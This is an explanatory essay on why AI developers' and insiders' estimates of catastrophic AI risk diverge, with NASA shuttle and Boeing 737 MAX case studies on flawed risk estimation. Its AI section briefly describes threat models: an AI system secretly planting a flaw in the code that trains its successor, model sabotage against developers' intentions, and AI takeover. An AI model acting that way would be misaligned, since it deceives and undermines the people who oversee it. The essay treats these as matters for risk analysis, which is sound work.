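# Why AI developers' estimates of catastrophic risk diverge, and how to audit them

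## What AI developers' risk numbers refer to

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or lasting damage to society. Anthropic has published verdicts such as "low" and "very low". Some current and former employees of these companies have given personal probabilities of 10% or more that AI will kill everyone or take control of the world. Such a personal estimate is usually called p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains as a best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. "Doom" has no fixed meaning, and some people use it for human extinction, others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Strictly, a risk estimate gives a probability, range or verbal level for a defined harmful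 event over a defined period, and many p(doom) figures do not meet that definition. A company's "very low" and an employee's estimate of 10% or more may therefore contradict each other, or they may refer to different events or periods.

### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from very large amounts of text. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces his posts. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who build AI sincerely think it might kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability.

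Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human goals and values), did give a number. He replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Maxwell also reports that Hubinger considers the risk from today's models to be low. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, gave no number but wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

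Less than a year earlier, Hubinger had reviewed a company report with a much less alarming conclusion. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler wrote the internal review, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote an independent one. Both sets of reviewers agreed with the level of risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence behind it.

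The 2025 report covered sabotage by models in use that summer, chiefly Claude Opus 4, while Hubinger's post covered anything AI might do to humanity up to about 2036, including systems that nobody has built. The difference between them therefore doesn't imply that he changed his mind, or that he says one thing in company documents and another on social media.

The post also lost some precision as other people repeated it. Hubinger agreed with Coxon, but the 10% is for the "next decade", which ends about six years after Coxon's "end of the decade" (around 2030), so it is not an estimate for Coxon's period. Maxwell's opening sentence adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), credits the number to Coxon. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reminded readers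 that the number was a personal estimate, not a company forecast.

### Other figures from insiders

Several other people with inside knowledge of AI development have publicly given numbers. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave one in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research. He called the figure "ridiculously high". Reuters described the video in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a figure to Axios in 2025, which Axios repeated in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. *Experts are highly concerned*, a collection of such statements, includes a differently worded one from him.

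Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, repeated his estimate in an October 2026 interview with the Guardian. A Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), gives the period the estimate covers as the coming decades. A month earlier, Hinton said on the BBC that the danger might now be ten years away or less, though he once thought it was 30 to 50 years away.

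Paul Christiano's statements are the most detailed. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. He gave a short-term estimate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), where he spoke as a private citizen and not for the board. He gave a three-year estimate in a lecture in Toronto (reported in Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

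| Who | Event | Period | Condition | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None given | Above 10% | Maxwell |
| Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | None reported | None reported | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | None reported | 25% | Axios |
| Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None reported | None reported | 10–25% | *Experts are highly concerned* |
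| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | Coming decades | None reported | 10–20% | 凤凰网 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | None given | Nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | Developers go full speed, without precautions that slow them much | "Significantly more" than 10% | Patel |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Next three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" | Wells |

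The number 10 appears in most of these rows, but it seldom refers to the same event over the same period. Newspapers that rank the figures by pessimism are comparing estimates of extinction with estimates of takeover, over periods that range from one year to several decades.

### What a usable estimate has to specify

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and control events as humans do today, and in which a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one individual against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, but a takeover that left everybody alive would still count. One person's estimates for the same period can differ widely depending on the event. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous researcher on the alignment team of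 a major AI company gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then.

The definition of an event also needs to state its severity, because most harmful events can vary in scale. "Really, really badly" could cover a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity or one that kills everyone. A cyberattack on a power grid is a catastrophe only by some definitions. Amodei's two figures cannot count as estimates of extinction, though people often list them beside Hubinger's as if they were.

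It also helps to specify a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, and by which steps. In one threat model, a terrorist group uses a chatbot's advice to make a pathogen. In another, an AI system that writes a company's software hides a flaw in the code that trains its successor. The 2025 sabotage report covered only threat models that start with the AI system's own misbehaviour. Hubinger's "AI could kill all humans" doesn't specify how, so read literally it also includes the terrorist example.

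Two estimates with the same percentage can describe very different risks if they cover different periods. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while a risk of 10% a year would accumulate to 65% over ten years. The average yearly rates implied by Hubinger's "above 10%" and Christiano's "10%" could therefore differ by a factor of ten, even though the two figures appear to agree.

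Stating the conditions behind an estimate also makes it easier to assess. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and on roughly the same assumption he puts the one-year risk of takeover at significantly more than 10%. If takeover requires superintelligence first, these estimates together imply a well over 30% chance of takeover within the year if superintelligence arrives in that time. A critic can then identify whether the chance of superintelligence or the risk that follows it seems wrong, which would not be possible from Christiano's 10% estimate for the first year alone. That 10% estimate includes the possibility of a slowdown, whereas the roughly 50% estimate over three years assumes there is none, so subtracting one from the other does not give the risk in years two and three.

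Finally, a risk estimate needs to specify whose systems produce the risk. Every figure in the table covers AI from all developers in all countries, while a company's assessment covers its own models.

### Four quantities behind one word

Once these parts are in place, it becomes clear that people use "AI risk" for at least four different quantities.

Lifetime p(doom) is the chance that AI ever causes extinction or something comparable. It has no end date, so it covers all future AI systems, mistakes and safeguards. Nanda's figure, as reported, is most naturally read this way. A person's lifetime p(doom) cannot be lower than their figure for a decade, because it includes that decade.

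The risk from present models is the chance that existing systems cause a catastrophe over a stated period. Hubinger's "low" refers to this risk, as does the finding in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Axios, that the systems of its time could not cause humanity to lose control. Such assessments go out of date quickly. In its August 2026 assessment, Anthropic still rated the risk from AI that carries out research by itself with catastrophic results as "low", but according to Maxwell, it was less confident than before.

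The absolute risk from a type of AI system is the total risk it poses to the world, and a developer's marginal risk is the part that would disappear if that developer withdrew its model. Marginal risk can be zero even when absolute risk is large. Suppose that five companies train their systems by the same method, and that the method has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes any such system disastrous. The absolute risk is 10%. If one company stops, the other four carry on and the risk is still 10%, so each of the five can correctly report that it adds nothing. A low marginal figure is useful for deciding what one company should do, but readers can infer very little from it about the absolute risk.

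Finally, a developer may report whether a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a fuller analysis. This is a yes-or-no result, not a probability of harm. A model that crosses the threshold may pose little risk because the developer guards it well, while a model below it may still do damage in a way the developer did not foresee when writing the policy.

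Bowman and colleagues wrote Anthropic's 2025 risk report as practice for a requirement in the company's policy at the time. Once a model passed a threshold that none had then reached, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Bowman and colleagues deliberately called their document a risk report instead, because a safety case would have implied that the company had met a level of risk fixed in advance. They only estimated the existing level, so a reader who fully accepts their estimate of "very low" still can't tell from it whether the risk is low enough.

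### How "very low" can grow to 12%

A made-up example shows that a person can hold both of Hubinger's views without contradiction. In this example, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% this year and doubles every year as systems become more capable and do more unsupervised. Each year's figure is the chance of a catastrophe in that year if none has happened before.

To find the accumulated risk, one works out the chance of getting through every year safely and takes it away from 1. The chance of surviving the first year is 0.999, the second 0.998, the third 0.996, and so on:

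1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984 × 0.968 × 0.936) ≈ 0.122

| Year | Risk in that year | Accumulated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 12.2% |

(Simply adding up the yearly risks gives 12.7%. That is slightly too much, since it goes on counting later risks in the cases where the catastrophe has already happened.)

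Someone who accepted this table's figures could consistently say that the present risk is very low and that the risk over the next decade is above 10%. About half of the total risk falls in the seventh year, and three quarters falls in the last two years. Even a careful and honest examination of the first year's models would therefore barely test the part of the forecast that matters most.

### What the arithmetic does not settle

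The example shows that the two statements can be consistent, not that either is true. The total depends heavily on a growth rate that nobody has measured. If the yearly risk grows by half each year instead of doubling, the total after seven years is about 3%. If it triples, the total is about 82%. If it doubles until the fourth year and then stays level, perhaps because safety research has caught up, the total is just under 4%. The total also depends on the starting risk, which "very low" does not specify. Starting from one in ten thousand, seven years of doubling give 1.3%. Tests of present models can help estimate the starting risk, but they provide much less information about the growth rate. People with the same test results can therefore assume different growth rates and reach totals that differ by a factor of twenty or more.

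Part of that disagreement is about whether very powerful systems are coming soon. The Next Web notes that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero because they do not think the field is on course for the jump in ability that the warnings describe. Another part is about which past events make a fair comparison, which arithmetic on yearly risks cannot settle. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected precedents and analogies that people use for AI far more capable than humans, such as the effect of human intelligence on the world or the record of corporations. Depending on how one combined and interpreted them, the starting estimate for human extinction from such AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

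Christiano's one-year figure is harder to reconcile with a company's "low" risk rating than Hubinger's ten-year figure is. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year, the average rate over the next twelve months would have to be around a hundred times that for the total to reach about 10%. This is possible if nearly all of the danger comes from systems that developers will finish during the year, which seems to be what Christiano has in mind. A "low" rating would then contradict his estimate if it covered the whole year, but not if it covered only the company's current models, because it would leave out the systems he is worried about.

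People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Two people could both estimate a 2% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether anyone may impose that risk on everybody else. When he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano said he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

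People usually judge probability estimates by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about one in ten of the days for which the forecast was 10%. Checking this takes hundreds of days, because a single day can't show whether 10% was the right figure. There can be no such series for human extinction. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, therefore objects that a figure such as Hubinger's sounds like an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has made much the same objection to Hinton's number.

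Hinton largely concedes this objection. He told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", and he told the Guardian that he was not forecasting anything and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could happen. Yet he also told the BBC that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, which is a claim about the size of the risk. The objection also applies to low figures, because a forecaster who says 0.1% has no more past extinctions to cite than one who says 10%, and both would expect a given year to pass without one.

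## The space shuttle: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

People inside NASA, the US space agency, gave very different probabilities for a space shuttle disaster, and a disaster then happened. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011. The main estimates were all for the loss of a shuttle and its crew on a single flight, so unlike most of the AI figures above, they contradicted one another.

The 25th shuttle flight ended on 28 January 1986, when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and all seven people on board died. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the commission traced the accident to a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets that help lift the shuttle off the ground. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint.

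The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote about the conflicting estimates in Appendix F of its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

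### Where each number came from

The estimate with the clearest basis came from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer. He had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground control could destroy it if it was falling onto a city. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. That count included new rockets whose designers were still finding faults, so Feynman considered 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature ones. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk calculated for a single rocket.

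In a lecture the following year, Feynman (1987) said that Ullian had settled on a risk of about 1 in 100, high enough to justify the charges. Senior NASA officials told Ullian that the charges were unnecessary because the probability of failure was 1 in 100,000.

Nobody seems to have calculated the figure of 1 in 100,000. In a safety study of February 1985, NASA set aside the record of earlier rockets because they had carried no crew. It reasoned that because the shuttle did carry a crew, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA also wrote in the study that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgment, while uncrewed ones used numerical probabilities.

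This distrust of numbers went back to the Apollo programme. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that Apollo's analysts had used deliberately pessimistic failure rates for spacecraft parts. The calculated chances of success were so low that NASA turned away from the method. A few years later, people at NASA were casually quoting failure probabilities of one in 100,000 or one in a million. When NASA did pay for small risk studies of the shuttle, it made the analysts treat its own experts' opinions as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster failing at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis, and the analysts therefore concluded that NASA would lose a shuttle once in several thousand flights.

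NASA officials at various times put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000 for a booster, for the main engines and for the shuttle as a whole. These estimates can't all be right, because two boosters and a set of engines at 1 in 100,000 each already add up to 3 in 100,000, without counting the rest of the vehicle. The officials seem to have used the number more to express confidence than to report the result of a calculation.

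The shuttle's three liquid-fuel main engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but Feynman investigated them to see whether the problems went beyond the boosters. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is at least one surprise in 500 uses of an engine. Having three engines raises the risk, but the shuttle could survive some failures, so he took 1 in 500 as the minimum risk of the engines causing a mission to fail. Known but unsolved problems added to that risk.

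| Who | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Feynman, from the running record | At least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. The manufacturer's engineers put the risk at ten times the figure given by NASA's management, but at less than a thirtieth of the figure given by the engineers at Marshall. The highest estimate came from someone on the staff of neither NASA nor the manufacturer. Appendix F doesn't explain how anyone except Feynman reached their figures.

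The Marshall figure probably comes from a meeting that Feynman described in his lecture. He asked whether engineers and managers disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters, and a middle manager named Lovingood said they did not. Feynman then asked Lovingood and three engineers to write down the probability that the engines would make a flight fail. All three engineers wrote about 1 in 200 (Appendix F has 1 in 300). Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 percent confident, then added "minus epsilon", a mathematician's term for a tiny amount. Feynman asked what epsilon was, and Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

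The engineers wrote their answers before they heard their manager's, a precaution that formal methods of collecting expert estimates also use. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than it seems, because three colleagues who work from the same data can share the same mistake, and they answered shortly after an accident that would have shaken anyone's confidence. The accident is less likely to have biased Ullian's count, which covers earlier flights.

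### The reasoning behind the low numbers

The booster's designers had not intended the O-rings to erode, but hot gas damaged them on several flights, and each time the shuttle returned safely. At the Flight Readiness Reviews, where NASA decided whether a shuttle was fit to launch, officials cited those flights as evidence that the next one would be safe. Feynman compared this to a player of Russian roulette who takes comfort from surviving the first shot. The damage varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody understood why, so NASA had no reason to assume that the worst case had already occurred.

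Officials also misused the idea of a safety factor. On one earlier flight, gas had eaten a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". In ordinary engineering, a bridge that has to carry 10 tonnes has a safety factor of three if it can carry 30 tonnes undamaged. The margin allows for unexpected loads and hidden flaws. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the normal 10 tonnes, the design has failed and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing.

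A mathematical model made the erosion argument look more rigorous. Its makers assumed that erosion grew with the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the rubber, a value they got from a line fitted to data on a similar material. Some of those data points showed twice the erosion the line predicted. For that reason alone, if the model predicted erosion of one third of the radius, the actual erosion could easily have been two thirds. The strength of the gas jet was also uncertain.

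The 1985 claim that crewed flight was "necessarily" reliable assumes that the hardware was reliable because the programme required it to be. Having a crew on board may be a good reason to inspect the rocket more carefully, but someone still has to find out how much the inspections improve reliability. NASA was also inconsistent in rejecting Ullian's historical record and then appealing to its own "historically" high rate of success.

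Standards for the engines slipped in a similar way. NASA's original rule was to approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. Then inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, the earliest after 1,375 seconds (adjusted to full power). NASA set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds, which eliminated the twofold margin. The crack could have formed much earlier, since the last clean inspection had been at 1,100 seconds, and later tests did find cracks at 1,150. Some people then argued that only a blade that broke completely should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

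Feynman found no such decline in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each version as a hostile customer might, and everyone took errors found late very seriously. But a good process does not imply a tiny probability of failure. Orr, who had worked on testing the software, reports in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015) that it still contained more than 300 errors when Challenger flew, a few of which could have killed a crew in rare circumstances. NASA later estimated the risk of a fatal software error during the first flight's ascent at 1 in 600, far above 1 in 100,000, even though the software was the part of the shuttle that impressed Feynman most.

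### What 25 flights could show

If the chance of losing a shuttle is *p* on every flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵. The table also includes a risk of 1 in 10, which matters later.

| Risk per flight | No loss in the first 24 flights | At least one loss in 25 flights | Exactly one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.025% | 0.025% |
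| 1 in 100 | 79% | 22% | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 93% | 20% |

The first column of results quantifies the Russian roulette argument. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record was almost certain if management was right but also likely if the engineers were, so it gave hardly any reason to prefer one figure to the other.

The accident was much more informative. A loss within 25 flights was nearly 900 times as likely if the engineers' figure was right as if management's was. Suppose someone had been 99% sure of management's 1 in 100,000 and had given the remaining 1% to the engineers' 1 in 100. After the accident, they should have been only about 10% sure of management's figure.

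The shuttle programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. At a constant risk of 1 in 100,000, which was management's estimate, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights is about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it is 39%. The risk did not stay constant, because NASA redesigned parts of the shuttle after each accident, but no plausible correction for this would make management's estimate credible.

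As the last column of the table shows, one loss in 25 flights is almost exactly as likely if the risk of loss per flight is 1 in 10 as if it is 1 in 100. The early flight record therefore could not show whether the engineers had also been too optimistic. Anyone who wanted to find out had to look at how the shuttle could fail.

### NASA's later estimates

After Challenger, NASA gradually adopted probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that estimates a system's probability of failure from the probabilities of part failures and sequences of events. It did so at first partly because the Galileo space probe carried plutonium, and NASA needed an independent study of the shuttle's risk before it could launch the probe. More studies followed. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares some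 of them with NASA's own retrospective assessment of the programme.

| Study | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo launch study | 1 in 78 (median) | Paté-Cornell and Dillon |
| First attempt at a comprehensive study, 1995 | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 | Paté-Cornell and Dillon |
| Study of limited scope, 1998 | 1 in 234 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| Later full studies | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 | Benjamin and colleagues |
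| Look back from 2011, Challenger's last flight | 1 in 10 | Benjamin and colleagues |

All of these estimates are hundreds of times higher than management's old figure, but they did not steadily become more accurate. The lowest, 1 in 234, dates from 1998. Late that year, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the shuttle's external fuel tank. More foam then broke off and hit the shuttle, and NASA later estimated that the total risk had risen by about 80%. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a senior NASA official nevertheless testified in September 2001 that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. By 2005, NASA's rough estimate was back at about 1 in 100. A spokesman told The New York Times (2005) that the number had risen "because we have a better understanding" of the shuttle.

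At the end of the programme, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to the shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. It put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper report from the same year with slightly different figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. On both sets of figures, the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after the two accidents and reached 1 in 90 by the end.

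If these results are right, the engineers' 1 in 100 was too low by a factor of ten, and management's figure was too low by a factor of ten thousand. Hindsight may have pushed the new estimate up, though. It was made with the knowledge that O-rings and foam had each destroyed a shuttle, and NASA's shuttle programme manager, John Shannon, said there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. The first 25 flights had one loss, fewer than the two or three expected at a risk of 1 in 10, but a risk that high would still produce one loss or none about 27% of the time.

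Benjamin and colleagues removed the lessons of both accidents from the model to separate what people could have known from what only the accidents revealed. They found that the actual risk on Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have shown. On these figures, a careful study in early 1986 would have given roughly 1 in 50. The engineers' estimate would then have been within a factor of two of the best available analysis, and most of their remaining error would have come from hazards that nobody had fully appreciated. The gap between actual and assessed risk was about a factor of ten for early rockets of the Soviet Soyuz family and about a factor of three for the American Atlas. The Delta rocket had almost no gap, because its designers had already learned from the failures of its predecessor, Thor.

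Ullian's raw count gives a failure rate of 1 in 25 for one rocket, or about 1 in 12 for two boosters, which is surprisingly close to the figure NASA later calculated for the first flight. The match is partly luck, because NASA's figure includes foam strikes and other dangers unrelated to the boosters. But the lower estimates of 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 depended on treating the shuttle as a mature or exceptionally well-inspected rocket, which was not yet justified in its first years.

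### Did managers overrule the engineers, or did both accept the damage?

Feynman suggested two explanations for management's number. NASA's leaders may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the number because they communicated so badly with their engineers. In his lecture, he combined the two, suggesting that the leaders had promised Congress a cheap shuttle that flew often and preferred not to hear about problems that would make those promises dishonest. He presented this as a theory and admitted that many people had told him it was wrong.

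The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave an explanation that does not depend on anyone exaggerating. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, popularised the term "normalization of deviance". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as a process in which departures from safety rules become ingrained in an organisation through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. Engineers are part of this process, and in a later chapter on both shuttle accidents, Vaughan writes that technical experts "defined risk away" for years.

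The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to accept O-ring erosion on the shuttle. When the erosion first appeared, it violated the design. Engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage and recommended flying. After that, they treated similar erosion as normal, and each slightly worse case that did no harm widened the range they accepted. NASA also relaxed the joint's official rating. Its policy was not to fly with certain critical parts without a waiver that included a written justification, according to a National Academies review of the system. NASA had raised the booster joint to the most serious category, but it later moved the joint down to a category for parts with a backup. A month before Challenger's last flight, it closed the problem in its tracking system.

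On this view, Feynman's Russian roulette comparison is unfair, because a roulette player knows that the next shot may be fatal. NASA's staff considered one launch at a time, and each decision looked reasonable to them. However, the Board's support for Vaughan isn't independent. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter that contains this support.

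The night before the launch fits the older story of managers overruling engineers much better. The forecast was for exceptional cold, which stiffens rubber. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Challenger launched at 29°F. In a teleconference of 34 people, NASA's booster manager attacked the engineers' reasoning, and Thiokol asked for a private discussion. There, a senior vice president told his fellow managers to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. Only the managers voted, and Thiokol withdrew its objection. When a NASA official then asked if anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Engineers who still disagreed later testified that management's authority had intimidated them and that they lacked the data to argue further.

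Both accounts are accurate, but for different periods. Managers did override the engineers that night. But engineers had helped to approve the joint for years, which weakened their position when they changed their minds. In 1985 they had realised that they needed data on how cold affected the O-rings, but the work got low priority, partly because the erosion seen so far was considered normal. So on the night they could point to a worrying pattern but not quantify it. Although NASA had preferred engineering judgment to numbers when it defended the shuttle's reliability, it rejected its contractor's engineering judgment because there were no numbers to support it, and in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe.

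The later risk figures also support Vaughan's account of the longer history. A careful study in 1986 would have underestimated the risk by a factor of five, mainly because of O-rings and foam, the two problems that both engineers and managers had come to accept. But she may understate how much engineers differed, and the official analyses made the staff look more united than they were. The Board notes that booster engineers wrote increasingly worried documents before Challenger, and Feynman mentions letters with phrases such as "HELP!" and "RED ALERT".

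This affects how much an outsider can learn by asking engineers for their private views. Feynman's slips of paper exposed an absurd official number, and they would have been enough to find the true risk if managers alone had been at fault. But if NASA's later estimate is roughly right, someone who relied entirely on the engineers' 1 in 100 would still have underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten.

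### Columbia

NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint and preparing the shuttle to fly again. It reorganised the programme's management and opened a new safety office at headquarters, though the office lacked the direct authority over safety that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Its reviewers nearly doubled the list of critical parts, from 2,369 to 4,686. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew.

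In January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of foam from the external tank struck its left wing. The shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died. The foam's history was much like that of the O-rings. The design did not allow for such strikes, but foam had come off one part of the tank on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. NASA treated the damage as maintenance, since it replaced heat-shield tiles after every flight anyway. Three months before Columbia's launch, a large piece hit one of the boosters on another shuttle. Managers did not record it as an in-flight anomaly, and they let the deadline for corrective action slip until after Columbia's mission.

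Engineers again worried before the outcome was known. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers cancelled the first request and asked for proof of a "mandatory need", which only the pictures could have supplied. Analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the impact was 400 times outside the model's validated range. They reported their result as uncertain, but a manager left out the uncertainty when summarising the result aloud for the team in charge of the mission.

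Risk analysts had also warned NASA about the foam. A study of the heat shield that NASA commissioned in the early 1990s attributed about 10% of the shuttle's total risk to the tiles. By then the shuttle had lost two tiles in flight, one after being hit by debris that probably came from the tank's insulation. Two years before the accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon used foam hitting the tiles as an example of a danger that analysts would miss if they studied each part separately. They noted that different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. The analysts had identified the mechanism but not the exact accident, because the fatal strike was on the wing's front edge, which has carbon panels instead of tiles. Their warnings did not change how managers classified the foam.

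The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan contributed to the report, which may justify discounting this conclusion a little, but several of the findings are facts that do not depend on her theory. NASA's safety staff got much of their funding from the programme whose risks they were checking. None of them took part in the Challenger teleconference, because nobody thought to call them. In 2003, safety staff attended the meetings about the foam and agreed with what they heard.

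The Board found no record of growing concern about foam like the one booster engineers had left before Challenger, which suggests that engineers had accepted the foam problem even more completely. The Board recommended a separate technical authority, with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedules or costs. Only this authority could waive a technical requirement, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly.

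## Airliners and nuclear reactors: estimates that failed in other ways

NASA's managers had no calculation behind their figure of 1 in 100,000. Boeing, the Japanese power company TEPCO and the US nuclear regulator did test or calculate, but still went wrong. Boeing relied on an assumption about pilots that it had not tested properly. TEPCO calculated how high a tsunami could reach but did not modify its nuclear plant. The US regulator published a study of reactor accidents, but the study's error margins were much too narrow.

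### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. One crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. The software corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

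Before the MAX could carry passengers, Boeing had to estimate how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. Manufacturers class such failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing chose "major" for normal flight, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents. A major failure should be rare and may leave the crew with more work or less control. Boeing's rating was too low to require a backup sensor, so MCAS acted on one sensor at a time, although every MAX carried two.

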